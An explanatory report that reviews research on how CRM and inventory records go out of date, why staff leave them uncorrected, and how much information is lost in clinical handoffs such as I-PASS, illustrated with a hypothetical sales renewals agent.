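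The survey probably overstates how many CRM records go wrong. Coe counted people who kept their title but had a new assignment, which many CRM systems would not record. People who go to marketing seminars may also change jobs more often than their customers do, and 29.6% of those surveyed had changed companies within the year. Coe later asked a similar question at seminars elsewhere and got 70% from about 100 people in London and 45% from 50 people in Shanghai.

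Others have repeated Coe's results without citing the source, sometimes changing their meaning. ZoomInfo lists annual changes that match Coe's figures after rounding, but it claims that 34% of companies change their names each year. In Coe's survey, 34.2% of the cards had a different company name, mostly because the person had changed jobs. Only 4.6% of the companies had renamed themselves.

Sellers who test their own lists get results in between. Electric Marketing, which sells contact lists, checked one of its files and found that about 50% of the records had changed within a year, compared with an "industry standard" of 30%. It got the same result from two more files. It suspects that much of the difference is because it covers large, fast-changing businesses.

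Errors that occur together are easier for an agent to correct than independent ones, which would need separate checks. If the agent learns that one field is wrong because a contact has changed employers, it should doubt the contact's other fields too, and one question to the account manager could fix all of them.

### Working out the currency of one entry

These rates describe whole databases, but an agent about to send a quote needs to know about one entry. Heinrich, Kaiser and Klier, in *A Procedure to Develop Metrics for Currency and Its Application in CRM*, start from a simple formula:

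currency = exp(−decay rate × age)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the age is the time since someone collected the value. With a decay rate of 0.255 a year, a contact collected six months ago has a currency of exp(−0.255 × 0.5), or 88%, and one collected two years ago has a currency of 60%. A date of birth never changes, so its decay rate is zero and its currency is always 100%.

The age has to be the time since a person last confirmed that particular value, not the time since the record's "last modified" date. The formula also assumes the value was right to begin with. If only 95% of contacts were correct when someone typed them in, the chance that a one-year-old entry is right falls from 77.5% to about 74%.

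A company can estimate the decay rate from public statistics, its own past data, a survey of some customers or the judgement of experienced staff. If customers stay at an address for ten years on average, for example, the decay rate for addresses is 1/10, or 0.1 a year.

The formula uses a constant decay rate, so an old entry that is still correct is no more likely to become wrong next month than a new one. Heinrich and colleagues think this is reasonable for addresses, but it doesn't work for facts with a natural end, such as a bank card's fixed expiry date or a contract that a customer can end only at the close of a quarter. They suggest a separate calculation for each. The software company's one-year subscriptions are similar, because customers who leave nearly always do so on one known date.

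Their main example is a customer whose professional status in the database is "student". Such a customer can stop being a student by dropping out or by graduating. In figures from the University of Vienna, the students who eventually dropped out did so at a fairly steady rate, so a constant rate suits them. Hardly anyone graduated early on, and then many did so around the twelfth semester. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each group and combined them, using an estimate that 64% of students graduate. After x semesters, the probability that someone is still a student is:

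1 − 0.64 × (1 − exp(−0.00002x⁴)) − 0.36 × (1 − exp(−0.18x))

The second term subtracts the graduates and the third subtracts the dropouts. After 4 semesters, 0.3% of students have graduated and 18.5% have dropped out, which leaves 81% still studying. After 12 semesters, 21.7% have graduated and 31.8% have dropped out, which leaves 46%.

The risk rises the longer someone has been a student. By the same formula, someone still a student after 4 semesters has an 83% chance of being one 4 semesters later. For someone still a student after 12 semesters, the chance is 42%. If the risk were constant, both people would have the same chance.

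The formula counts semesters from the start of the degree, and a company may not know when that was. Suppose a company recorded a customer as a student in the eighth semester and checks the record four semesters later. If it treats the customer as a fourth-semester student, it will get 81% instead of the correct figure of about 69%.

### A mobile operator's student campaign

Heinrich and colleagues tested the idea with a large German mobile phone company that wanted to offer students a new tariff. The company had 156,000 customers recorded as students and planned to write to 30% of them, or 46,800. Customers needed a certificate of enrolment to accept, so the offer was useless to anyone who had finished their studies.

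The company usually chose the customers recorded as students who spent the most. About 9% of customers had accepted offers in past campaigns, so the company expected about €281,400 in extra profit. But the researchers calculated that about 20,000 of the 46,800 customers on this list had less than an even chance of still being students. A likely reason is that former students with jobs spend more on their phones.

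The researchers drew up a second list of the same size, made up of the customers with the highest expected profit. They calculated this by multiplying each customer's yearly spending by the currency of the "student" entry and by the 5% extra return that the new tariff would bring. Only about 18,100 people were on both lists. The company wrote to all of the about 75,500 customers on either list so it could compare the two methods in the same campaign.

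| | Chosen by spending | Chosen by expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Customers selected | 46,800 | 46,800 |
| Customers who accepted | about 2,660 | about 5,380 |
| Acceptance rate | 5.7% | 11.5% |
| Average yearly spending | about €1,340 | about €1,150 |
| Extra profit | about €178,200 | about €309,200 |

The second list had lower-spending customers but brought in about 74% more profit. The company calculated every probability from published statistics and data it already had, without having to ask customers whether they were still studying.

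This is unusually good evidence for a data quality method, because the company contacted both groups and counted real acceptances. But it is only one project, as Heinrich and colleagues acknowledge. They also altered all the specific figures for confidentiality, though they say the basic results are unchanged. More up-to-date records may not explain the whole gain, because the two lists also differed in spending, and recent students may be keener on a student tariff than people near the end of a long degree. The profit figures are approximate, since they use the average spending of everyone on a list, not just those who accepted.

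The method could only remove people who had probably stopped being students, not find customers who had become students since the company recorded them as school pupils or apprentices. Similarly, an agent might use the formula to work out that the wholesaler's purchasing manager has probably left, but not to find the name of the finance director who took over.

### Values that change and change back

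*Using a Markov-Chain Model for Assessing Accuracy Degradation* (Wechsler and Even, 2012) presents a model that also covers what a value is likely to change to. A Markov chain is a set of possible states, with a probability of moving from each state to each of the others in a given period. These probabilities depend only on the current state. The paper uses marital status as an example. A single person may stay single or marry, and a married person may later divorce or be widowed.

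Suppose a CRM labels each customer "active" or "dormant". Each year, 10% of active customers become dormant and 30% of dormant ones become active again. After two years, an "active" entry is right if the customer stayed active throughout (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or went dormant and came back (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03), so it has an 84% chance of being current. For a "dormant" entry, the chance is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 52%. Two entries of the same age in the same field can therefore differ greatly in reliability. With more than two states, there are more paths to add up, which software does by multiplying the table of yearly probabilities by itself.

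Wechsler and Even tested the model on industry statistics instead of customer records. They took 14 years of government data on sales, revenue and exports for 124 industrial sectors and put each sector into one of ten bands for each measure. A record counted as out of date if any of the three bands had changed. They estimated the probabilities from 80% of the records, tested them on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different random splits.

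The model also predicted how many years it would take for accuracy to fall below various thresholds. Its predictions were exactly right in 56% of cases, too early in 37% and too late in 7%. An organisation that followed them would sometimes check its data sooner than necessary, but rarely too late. The simple exponential formula gave nearly the same accuracy estimates as the full model and takes much less computation.

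The results may not apply to a CRM. Wechsler and Even assumed that the probabilities are the same for every record and don't change over time, but they expect this assumption to be wrong in many real cases. For instance, a restaurant's contact and a bank's contact would need different probability tables.

A CRM also lacks the kind of history the model needs. The statistics office published new figures for every sector each year, so the researchers could see every year-to-year change. A CRM's history contains only the changes that staff entered. If the wholesaler's purchasing manager leaves and the account manager never updates the contact, the history will show no change, and a decay rate estimated from it will be too low.

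## Why do staff leave records uncorrected?

The account manager for the flooring wholesaler has known since December that its purchasing manager left. Correcting the CRM entry would take about a minute, but the account manager gains almost nothing from it, has paid work waiting, and sees nothing on the screen that looks wrong. If the CRM has been unreliable before, the account manager may put the new name in a private spreadsheet instead.

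### Who does the work and who benefits

In *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, a paper on computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), Grudin (1988) argued that software a whole group must keep up to date often fails because the people who have to do the extra work are often not the ones who benefit from it.

Grudin's simplest example is automatic meeting scheduling. A manager lists the people who should attend, and the software searches their electronic calendars for a time when everyone is free. In the 1980s, most people who kept such calendars were managers with secretaries. The software treated everyone else's empty calendar as free time and booked meetings that clashed with their other commitments. The manager who called the meeting stood to benefit, but the subordinates would have had to keep calendars they didn't otherwise need.

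Grudin thought companies kept paying for such features because managers decide what to build. Managers are good at judging what would help people like themselves but tend to overlook the work it creates for others.

A company could order staff to do the work. Grudin doubted that companies would do this for each new application, though they do change people's jobs for a large computer system. Many companies treat their CRM as a large system and make some fields mandatory. That gets the fields filled in once, but it doesn't make anyone notice when an entry goes out of date. Grudin preferred giving everyone a direct benefit from the software, cutting the extra work, or rewarding people for doing it.

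An agent may make staff even less likely to correct records. When account managers handled renewals themselves, a wrong contact could lead to an awkward email, so they had some reason to fix the record. Once the agent takes over, they have less reason even to open it. But an agent can also reduce the work by drafting the correction from an email or a recorded call, so that the account manager only has to confirm it.

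### Time, visibility and private notes

Record-keeping also takes time from the work people are paid for. *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems* (Kang and Gershwin, 2004) notes that shops typically reward cashiers for speed. If a customer buys one strawberry yoghurt and two vanilla ones at the same price, the cashier may scan the strawberry one three times. The customer pays the right amount and the queue moves faster, but the stock record shows two strawberry yoghurts too few and two vanilla ones too many.

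Salespeople may also doubt that anyone reads what they enter. Forrester's *Five Steps to an Annual Sales Force Automation Audit* says many companies require call reports, account plans and other entries that managers never seem to review. It's reasonable to take less care over a form that nobody reads. If an agent later starts reading those forms, staff may not know that the entries now matter.

Even someone who wants to correct the CRM may not know where to start, because a contact confirmed yesterday looks the same as one nobody has checked for three years. *The State of CRM Data Management in 2024* (2024) is a survey by Validity, which sells software for cleaning CRM data. Among respondents who said their company struggled with data quality, 68% named incomplete data as a problem and 65% named missing data, but only 49% named expired data. Expired entries may be less common, but the gap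 may also be partly because they are harder to notice than blank fields.

People who distrust a database sometimes keep their real records elsewhere. Axelerant, a digital services company, quotes a team that tracked its sales calls and campaigns in Excel and then copied the results into Salesforce, its CRM. An agent with access only to Salesforce would see only the copy. People who rely on their own spreadsheet also have less reason to correct the shared record, which then becomes even less trustworthy. This is one anecdote from a company with services to sell, so it shows how the problem can arise but not how common it is.

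### Do salespeople benefit from the CRM?

Studies of salespeople give Grudin's argument some indirect support. Serdaroglu's *Sales Force Automation Use and Salesperson Performance*, which drew on the pharmaceutical industry, found that sales technology improved performance directly when salespeople used it to manage customer relationships. When they used it for internal coordination, any benefit was indirect. Correcting an entry for a colleague or an agent is closer to internal coordination, so a salesperson would gain less from it.

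Other findings suggest that salespeople do gain from using the software fully. *An Analysis of the Effects of Sales Force Automation on Salesperson Perceptions*, by Stoddard, Clopton and Avila, found that more comprehensive use helped salespeople manage their accounts better. BCG, a consultancy, says managers should explain to sales staff that a little effort up front will save them much more time later. If that's true, staff may leave records uncorrected partly because no one has convinced them that the effort is worthwhile.

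But these findings and recommendations concern sales performance, not whether entries are right. A salesperson can benefit greatly from using a CRM to look up past orders and set reminders, yet gain nothing from correcting a field that an AI agent will need later. Grudin's explanation fits CRM records well, but this research doesn't test it directly.

### What managers believe about their data

Managers who think the records are fine have little reason to give staff time to correct them. A survey by SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan, seems to show that chief executives are badly misinformed. The school surveyed 65 Italian firms in March 2026, and 76.9% of them had a CRM. According to *We have CRM adoption, but a lot of work remains on data*, 47% of staff entered data manually, and 37.5% of companies had no data governance policy (rules on who looks after the data and how).

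The survey also found that 65.5% of staff lost at least an hour a week searching for and correcting data. For a five-person sales team at €35 an hour, SDA Bocconi puts the cost at €9,000 to €54,600 a year, which corresponds to one to six hours a week per person.

All the chief executives rated their company's data as good or excellent. SDA Bocconi describes a "trust gap" between them and operational staff, 45.2% of whom reported manual data entry. However, people can type correct data by hand, so that figure doesn't show how staff rate the data. A fairer comparison is with the 57.4% of the whole sample who considered their data inadequate, a finding SDA Bocconi reports under readiness for AI.

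The small number of executives is a bigger weakness. Owners and chief executives made up 9.4% of respondents, or about six people. Even in a random sample of six, all would rate their data this highly about one time in twenty if only 61% of all Italian chief executives did. The 50% of chief executives who said they already used autonomous agents were about three people.

Validity's survey of 1,241 CRM users and stakeholders was much larger. eWeek's *Study Looks at CRM Data, from Accuracy to Business Impact* (2022), written by a Validity executive, reports that 76% called their data good or very good at the start of the survey but later said poor data was costing their company sales. The two answers are compatible, although the article presents them as misplaced confidence. A company with the right contact for 95% of its customers has fairly good data but can still lose a renewal because of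 the other 5%.

Validity's later surveys are hard to reconcile. In 2024, 24% of CRM administrators said that less than half of their data was accurate and complete. A year later, according to Validity's *Organizations are betting on bad data*, 76% of respondents said so, although only 32% said their company had a data quality problem. Records are very unlikely to have become that much worse in a year. The two figures add up to 100%, so someone may have reversed the answers in one of the reports. A 2025 figure of 24% would fit much better with the 32% who said their company had a problem.

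The surveys also give conflicting evidence on whether senior people know less about bad data than their staff. In 2024, respondents at vice-president level or above were 69% less likely than average to have noticed customer data going out of date faster, which implies that about 15% of them had noticed, compared with 48% of all respondents. But in a 2026 survey of 500 marketers, Validity found that 78% of top executives had acted on an AI recommendation that they later suspected was wrong because of bad data, compared with 41% of staff without management duties. That gap may exist because executives act on more recommendations, but it doesn't suggest that they are unaware of the problem.

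Sources agree more that responsibility is often unclear. In 2024, 35% of respondents were unsure who was responsible for data accuracy, and 55% said their company had no full-time employee dedicated to CRM data quality. MarTech's *Marketers know AI is using bad data to make decisions* reports that only 41% of respondents in the 2026 survey said their organisation had a dedicated data governance team or owner. When no one is responsible for a record, staff who correct it do so voluntarily, for the benefit of whoever uses it next.

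Staff can also have a reason to make a record worse. In the 2022 survey, 75% of respondents said that employees fabricated data to tell decision-makers what they wanted to hear. The figure was 45% in 2024, but that question covered only companies whose leaders relied on data, so the two figures don't show a trend. Both are people's impressions of their colleagues, collected by a company with a product to sell. Still, if a sales manager judges account managers by the total value of their open deals, the account managers have a reason to leave a dead deal open, and an agent that reads the CRM will keep pursuing it.

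### How automatic reordering fails

Shops provide better evidence than surveys, because someone can count what is on the shelf and compare it with the record. Shops are also the closest precedent for agents in sales and support, because many have long used software that automatically reorders products based on stock records, and those records depend on the work of cashiers, warehouse staff and shelf stackers.

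Store inventory records are often wrong. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate. A record counted as inaccurate if it was off by even one unit, but the average error was five units, about 35% of the average stock on the shelf. Differences between stores accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in error, compared with 26.4% for differences between product categories, so a few careless stores can't explain the problem.

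Kang and Gershwin show how a small error of this kind can stop reordering completely. They simulated a product that sells about ten units a day. The software adds each delivery to the record and subtracts each sale. When the record, plus anything already on order, falls to 41 or below, the software orders 50 more, which arrive three days later. The failure develops as follows:

1. An item disappears. A customer steals it, for example. The till registers no sale, so the record is now one too high.
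2. The gap grows. After 20 such losses, a record of 41 means that only 21 items are left. The software places its order, but customers want about 30 during the three days before the delivery, so the shelf is empty for part of that time.
3. Sales stop. Eventually 42 items are missing, and the shelf is empty when the record says 42.
4. The record stops changing. It falls only when the till registers a sale, and customers can't buy a product that isn't there.
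5. No order goes out. Because 42 is above the threshold of 41, the software waits. As far as it can tell, the product is in stock and nobody wants it.

If one item disappears every five days, this takes about seven months. In the simulation, 0.5% of what customers wanted to buy over a year was unavailable when nothing disappeared. That share rose to 17% when undetected losses equalled 1% of demand, and to more than half when they equalled 2.4%. Lost sales could be ten to twenty times the number of items stolen.

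Shops with faster deliveries did worse in the simulation. They can wait until their stock is lower before they reorder, so fewer missing items are enough to stop them from reordering. With instant delivery, a 1% loss left about three quarters of demand unmet. The simulation assumes that nobody corrects the record for a year, but in a real shop an employee would probably notice an empty shelf sooner.

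Kang and Gershwin also tested a remedy that treats a lack of sales as evidence that the product is out of stock. If a product sells ten a day, the chance of a day without any demand is less than one in a million, so the shop can set the record to zero after a day without sales, and the software will reorder. If a product sells once a week, a day without sales is almost no evidence that it is out of stock.

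The renewals agent could fail in the same way. Suppose someone at the software company marks the wrong customer as having cancelled. The agent skips that customer, so it sends no quote and gets no reply that could reveal the mistake. About 20 renewals start each week, so nobody is likely to notice that one is missing.

### Which stock records are most often wrong?

Records that people handle more often tend to have larger errors. In *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (2025; journal version July 2026), Rekik, Oliva and colleagues compared about 140,000 stock records with physical counts. The records covered about 24,000 products in 11 stores of a large UK grocery chain. They found that 64.7% of the records were wrong, with 39.4% too high and 25.3% too low. DeHoratius and Raman had found almost exactly the same share of wrong records at a different kind of retailer.

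Errors were larger for products with more stock, more frequent deliveries or a short shelf life. When stock was 1% higher, the error was about 0.5% larger. Perishable products had errors about 6% larger than other products, after allowing for stock, sales, price and the number of deliveries. Staff have to rotate perishable products, check their dates, mark them down and throw away any that expire. Each task is another chance to make a mistake and leaves staff less attention for the others.

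Products on promotion had errors about 1% smaller, although promotions make a store busier and so might be expected to increase errors. Rekik and colleagues think this is because promotions involve extra checks. Staff verify the price tags and displays, and to claim reimbursement, the store needs sales records that can withstand an audit. That fits Grudin's argument, because someone checks these records and the company gets money from them. But the effect is small, and when the researchers measured errors as a percentage of stock, it could be due to chance.

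Staffing may matter too. Rekik and colleagues cite an earlier study of five stores in which full-time staff reduced errors but part-time staff did not. The errors also created extra work, which could lead to more errors.

### What a full count did for sales

Rekik and colleagues then tested whether correcting the records increases sales. The chain helped them choose two similar stores, and a coin toss decided which would get a full stock count. Stock in both stores had been counted about six months earlier. The researchers followed 5,657 products that both stores sold, for two months before the new count and two months after.

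Sales fell in both stores over that period, but less in the store with the count. The difference was about £0.40 per product, or 11% of average sales, and was larger in the second month than in the first. The researchers also estimated the effect separately according to whether the record had been right.

| Stock record before correction | Estimated effect on average sales per product |
|---|---|
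| Too high | +£1.05 |
| Correct | −£0.06 (could be chance) |
| Too low | −£0.19 (could be chance) |
| All products | +£0.40 |

The whole gain came from products whose records had overstated the stock, as Kang and Gershwin's account would predict. Once the count corrected these records, the software could start ordering again. A record that is too low makes the store order too much, which costs money but doesn't leave the shelf empty.

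With only one pair of stores, the 11% could partly reflect something else that happened near one of them, such as a competitor closing. The breakdown gives some protection against this, because a local event should also have raised sales of products with correct records. But products with overstated records tend to sell more anyway, and the equation behind the breakdown doesn't adjust for each product's earlier sales. Rekik and colleagues say their estimates didn't change when they allowed for differences between products.

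The 11% is also much larger than an earlier estimate. DeHoratius and Raman calculated by simulation that products stuck in this way cost their retailer about 1% of annual sales, though they believed the true loss was higher. It seems fairly safe to conclude that correcting overstated records increases sales, but a typical shop may gain much less than 11%.

Rekik and colleagues recommend giving priority to perishable products, which gained about £0.81 each from the count, compared with £0.20 for other products. But perishable products also sell much more, so the gains were similar as a share of sales, at roughly 13% and 11%.

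### Choosing which records to check

A store doesn't know which products have overstated records, so it has to use what it can see to guess which ones to count. *Evaluating Count Prioritization Procedures for Improving Inventory Accuracy in Retail Stores* (DeHoratius, Holzapfel and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of making that guess at dm, a European chain that sells personal care and household products. A team of students counted 500 items at 10 stores, and the researchers checked which methods would have picked out the errors.

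The best method for choosing which products to check depended on the goal. Checking products with high sales, high stock and a history of errors worked well for finding as many wrong records as possible. The best methods of this kind found more than twice as many errors as random checks. Checking products with low recorded stock was better for finding empty shelves that the software listed as stocked. The best method for this found more than eight times as many as random checks, probably because an error of only two items is enough to hide an empty shelf when the recorded stock is two.

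Simple rules did about as well as complex statistical models, as long as the rule suited the goal. Looking for visible problems was less useful. Staff at dm already walked through the stores noting products that seemed out of stock, but managers found this inefficient because the record was usually right about those products.

A company that wants to check its CRM has to choose between starting with busy accounts and starting with quiet ones. Busy accounts probably contain the most errors, since more people change them, but those people are also likely to notice a wrong contact. An error in an account that nobody has called for months may go unnoticed until the renewal fails.

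Checks can also introduce errors. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study of a US government supply agency in which the procedures for correcting discrepancies had caused about 80% of them. Similarly, if an account manager confirms 100 CRM contacts in five minutes without looking at them, every wrong contact gets a new confirmation date, and an agent that judges entries by how recently they were confirmed will treat those contacts as more reliable.

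## How much is lost when one person briefs the next?

The CRM has no field for some of what the renewals agent needs. The account manager for the flooring wholesaler knows that last autumn's outages annoyed the finance director and that price is now a sensitive subject, and has to brief the agent on this. The best evidence on how much information is lost in a briefing comes from clinical handoffs, in which hospital staff pass their patients to the next shift.

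Researchers have studied clinical handoffs closely because they are so common and a mistake can injure someone. *Problems with handoffs?* (Today's Hospitalist, 2011) gives one doctor's estimate of 4,000 handoffs a day at a 550-bed medical centre in San Francisco. Limits on junior doctors' hours have added to the number by shortening shifts. In *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (UChicago Medicine, 2010), Vineet Arora, a doctor who studies handoffs, calls this a trade-off between fatigue and familiarity, because the rested doctor who replaces a tired one may not know the case.

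### What gets through

In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (2010), Chang, Arora and colleagues studied first-year doctors at a children's hospital in Chicago. Interns finishing an overnight shift spent 10 to 15 minutes briefing the intern taking over, in a dedicated room with more experienced doctors supervising. The researchers then asked the incoming interns to list the most important things they had heard about each patient, and asked the outgoing interns to predict those lists. The 52 interviews covered 72 patients.

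In handoffs between interns, the outgoing intern failed to convey the most important item about a patient 60% of the time, despite believing the incoming intern had received it. The two also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items, such as why a patient was on a particular drug. Both still rated the handoffs highly.

To-do items got through 65% of the time and anticipatory guidance (advice on what to do if something happens) got through 69%, but plain knowledge about the patient got through 38% of the time.

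Later writers often describe the 60% as the share of information lost. Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, say that about 60% of the information about patients was lost, even though Keysar was one of Chang's co-authors. The study measured only whether the incoming intern named the crucial fact. According to *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), another paper from Keysar's laboratory, each incoming intern named three items per patient, so an intern who heard the crucial fact but ranked it fourth would count as having missed it. The three-item limit may also explain part of the gap between tasks and knowledge, since a doctor starting a shift is likely to think first of the jobs to be done.

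With only 72 patients, chance could move the 60% by about 11 percentage points in either direction. But even at the low end, two doctors who had just discussed a patient would have disagreed about half the time on what mattered most.

*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) measured what doctors leave out when they brief a colleague. In a simulated Friday evening shift in Geneva, 30 doctors each heard about four patients, took calls from a nurse that brought in two more, and then briefed a colleague on all six. Three senior doctors agreed on which facts were essential for each case.

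On average, the doctors passed on 52% of the essential facts, with individual scores from 16% to 68%. Only 37% of what they said was on the experts' list. Supervisors averaged 6.5 more years of experience than the residents but did no better. Longer briefings tended to be more complete, but they take time from a doctor who may be covering dozens of patients.

The 52% figure depends on the experts' list, and experts don't always agree. Huber and colleagues cite a study that found a 59% difference between a group's consensus and the answers of individual experts. Some of the doctors may have left out a fact because they reasonably thought it didn't matter. Still, the Geneva and Chicago studies are consistent with each other, and together they suggest that a briefing can fail in two ways. The sender may omit something, or the receiver may not see the importance of something the sender included.

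### Why the sender doesn't notice

Chang and colleagues explain their results with research on how people judge their own communication. Speakers know what they mean, so their words seem clearer to them than to anyone else. Keysar and Anne Henly tested this in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). According to Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, 40 speakers read out ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and tried to convey one meaning. When speakers thought the listener had understood, they were wrong 46% of the time. They made the opposite mistake, thinking the listener had misunderstood when the listener hadn't, in only 12% of cases.

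The speakers knew that the sentences were ambiguous but thought their intonation would make the meaning clear. In a second experiment, people who were told the intended meaning and listened to recordings did not systematically overestimate how well the listeners had understood. So knowing the intended meaning can't fully explain why the speakers overestimated, and Keysar suggests that the mental effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to notice how unclear they are. If the same is true of writing, a colleague who knows the customer may be a better judge of a briefing than the person who wrote it.

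Listeners also overestimate how well they understand. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, 120 Mandarin speakers each said 12 ambiguous phrases aloud to a Chinese listener, who chose among four possible meanings for each. The researchers then played the recordings to Americans who knew no Chinese and gave them English versions of the phrases and meanings. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

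| | Listener was right | Listener expected to be right | Speaker expected listener to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese listeners | 44% | 85% | 70% |
| American listeners | 35% | 65% | 50% |

In 61% of cases where both people spoke Chinese, both believed the listener had understood the phrase, and about half of those times they were wrong. Nearly 30% of all the phrases were therefore misunderstood without either person suspecting it, so neither was likely to ask a question or repeat the point. Their confidence was only weakly related to whether the listener was right.

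Some familiarity with a subject can make people overestimate their understanding more. Ren and colleagues found that Italians overestimated how much they understood more when listening to Spanish, which is close to Italian, than to a Chinese dialect. Mandarin speakers showed the reverse pattern. By analogy, a colleague who knows the wholesaler slightly may be more likely to misjudge a briefing than someone who has never heard of the company and knows to ask.

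The percentages in these experiments don't apply to hospitals, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous phrases and assigned the meanings at random. Doctors can also ask questions, which these listeners could not. The experiments explain well why the interns didn't notice their failures. They are less useful for explaining why the failures happened, since a tired intern may just forget to mention something.

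### When a case passes through several people

Losses add up when several people pass on the same case. In an experiment summarised on the research index SciSpace, nurses handed over 12 simulated patients five times in a row. With speech alone, they had lost all the data after three handoffs. When they took notes, the usual method on most wards, 31% of the data was still correct after five. When they also had a typed sheet, they lost very little.

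If every handoff with notes lost the same share of the data, each one kept about 79% of what it received (0.79⁵ = 0.31). That would leave 79% after one handoff, 62% after two, 49% after three and 39% after four. Losing 21% of the data in one handoff might seem acceptable, but a patient who stays in hospital for a week goes through many handoffs. Real losses should be smaller, because nurses can also check the chart and look at the patient.

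Paper also helped on a real trauma ward, where *Standardised proformas improve patient handover* found that a structured form raised the share of data doctors handed over from 73% to 93%. The doctors didn't know anyone was reviewing their handovers, so they had no reason to take extra care. But the researchers counted only what was on the sheets, so they may have missed facts that doctors passed on aloud.

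A handoff can also omit an entire patient. In *Impact of Education on Trauma Patients' Handover Quality*, doctors failed to hand over 18% of patients before a training programme and 6% afterwards. The average handover took about 30% longer after the training.

A written handoff sheet preserves mistakes as well as facts. In Today's Hospitalist, Arora complains that doctors copy a patient's entire history into the sheet, which hides what matters. Entries can also remain on the sheet after the treatment has changed, and the risk grows the longer a patient is in hospital. For anyone who has been in hospital three days or more, Arora updates the drugs, diagnoses and tasks before handing over.

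Conversation seems to help catch such mistakes. *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care* (Drach-Zahavy and Hadid, 2015) examined 200 handovers between nurses and found dosage discrepancies in 23%. Face-to-face updates with questions tended to be followed by fewer treatment errors on the next shift. This is only a correlation, and better-staffed wards may have both more time for questions and fewer errors. Combining a written record with a conversation is still reasonable, because the record preserves the details and the questions give people a chance to correct them.

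### I-PASS, step by step

I-PASS is a handoff method that combines the two. The name is a mnemonic for five elements, which Huber and colleagues and Osman, Hamed and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine*, set out as follows:

1. Illness severity. The sender starts with how sick the patient is and how urgently the patient needs attention.
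2. Patient summary. The sender gives a summary statement, the events that led to admission, what has happened in hospital, the current assessment and the plan.
3. Action list. The sender lists the tasks, when they are due and who is responsible for each.
4. Situation awareness and contingency planning. The sender explains what might go wrong and what to do about it, for example in the form "if the patient develops a fever, then…".
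5. Synthesis by receiver. The receiver summarises what they heard, asks questions and repeats the main tasks.

The third and fourth elements are the kinds of information that got through best in Chicago. The fifth lets the sender catch a misunderstanding that both people would otherwise miss. Doctors seldom summarise what they have heard unprompted. In the Geneva simulation, where only two of the 30 doctors had any training in handoffs, all of them asked questions but only one gave a summary, and for just one patient.

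### Did I-PASS reduce medical errors?

The main test is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), which covered 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals. The researchers counted errors before and after the hospitals introduced the I-PASS handoff program for residents, who are doctors in specialist training. An adverse event is harm caused by medical care, and it is preventable if an error caused it.

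| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Nonpreventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 (could be chance) |
| Length of spoken handoff per patient | 2.4 minutes | 2.5 minutes (could be chance) |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%, or about one fewer for every 70 admissions. Handoffs took no longer, and doctors spent about as much time with patients and at the computer as before. All 14 elements that the researchers looked for in written and spoken handoffs became more common.

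The study compared two periods and had no control group, so something else may have reduced errors at the same time. But nonpreventable events barely changed, and they should also have fallen if the second group of patients had been healthier or the researchers had looked less hard for problems. This makes the result more believable.

But the check can't rule out other improvements that would prevent errors, such as safer software for ordering drugs. It is also imprecise, because if half the admissions were in each period, there were only about 160 nonpreventable events before and 150 after. A true fall of a quarter could easily produce those numbers, and preventable events fell by not much more than that.

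Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, but I-PASS may also have worked at the other three. An average hospital in the study had about 600 admissions in each period. If its error rates matched the overall ones, it had roughly 146 errors before I-PASS and 112 after. With numbers that small, a hospital has only slightly better than an even chance of showing a statistically significant fall, so we would expect about five of the nine to show one if I-PASS worked equally well everywhere.

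It is harder to say which part of the programme worked, because the hospitals also trained the residents, had senior doctors observe handoffs and ran a campaign to keep the method in use. A hospital that only prints the five headings on a form shouldn't expect the same results.

### Do the gains last?

Many of the same researchers later tried I-PASS in 32 hospitals with less money and a wider range of patients. In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) asked residents each month how many of their patients had been harmed by a poor handoff. Reports of major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year, and reports of minor harm fell from 17.5 to 9.3. Both rates fell by about 47%.

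The 47% is larger than the earlier 30% partly because it covers only harm that doctors blamed on a handoff. The 47% is also weaker evidence, because the residents knew that their hospital had introduced I-PASS, only 59% of the surveys came back, and the hospitals had applied to take part. Several of the researchers have a financial interest in a company that trains hospitals in handoffs, although they designed the study before the company existed and a separate team analysed the data.

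Handoffs kept improving through the first year. The share of observed sessions in which spoken handoffs usually or always included all five elements rose from 20% to 52% in the first six months, and to 66% in months seven to twelve. But mentors held monthly calls with each hospital throughout that period, so the study can't show what happens after the mentors leave.

In a pilot at a busy city hospital, experienced doctors used a written I-PASS handoff tool only 45% of the time and abandoned it when the project ended, according to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025). Yet 79% of survey respondents said they were satisfied with their handoffs.

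In interviews, staff said they had to fill in the form for every patient, including stable ones, and copy information from several places. Some doubted that the night staff read it. One stopped filling it in after a couple of months because it was "a ton of work" with little benefit. As with the office software Grudin described, one group did the extra work, here the day staff, and another was supposed to benefit, here the night staff. Many staff preferred the hospital's chat system, where they could see that a colleague had received the message. The hospital adopted only the mnemonic and the form, without the full training programme, so the pilot is not a fair test of I-PASS as a whole.

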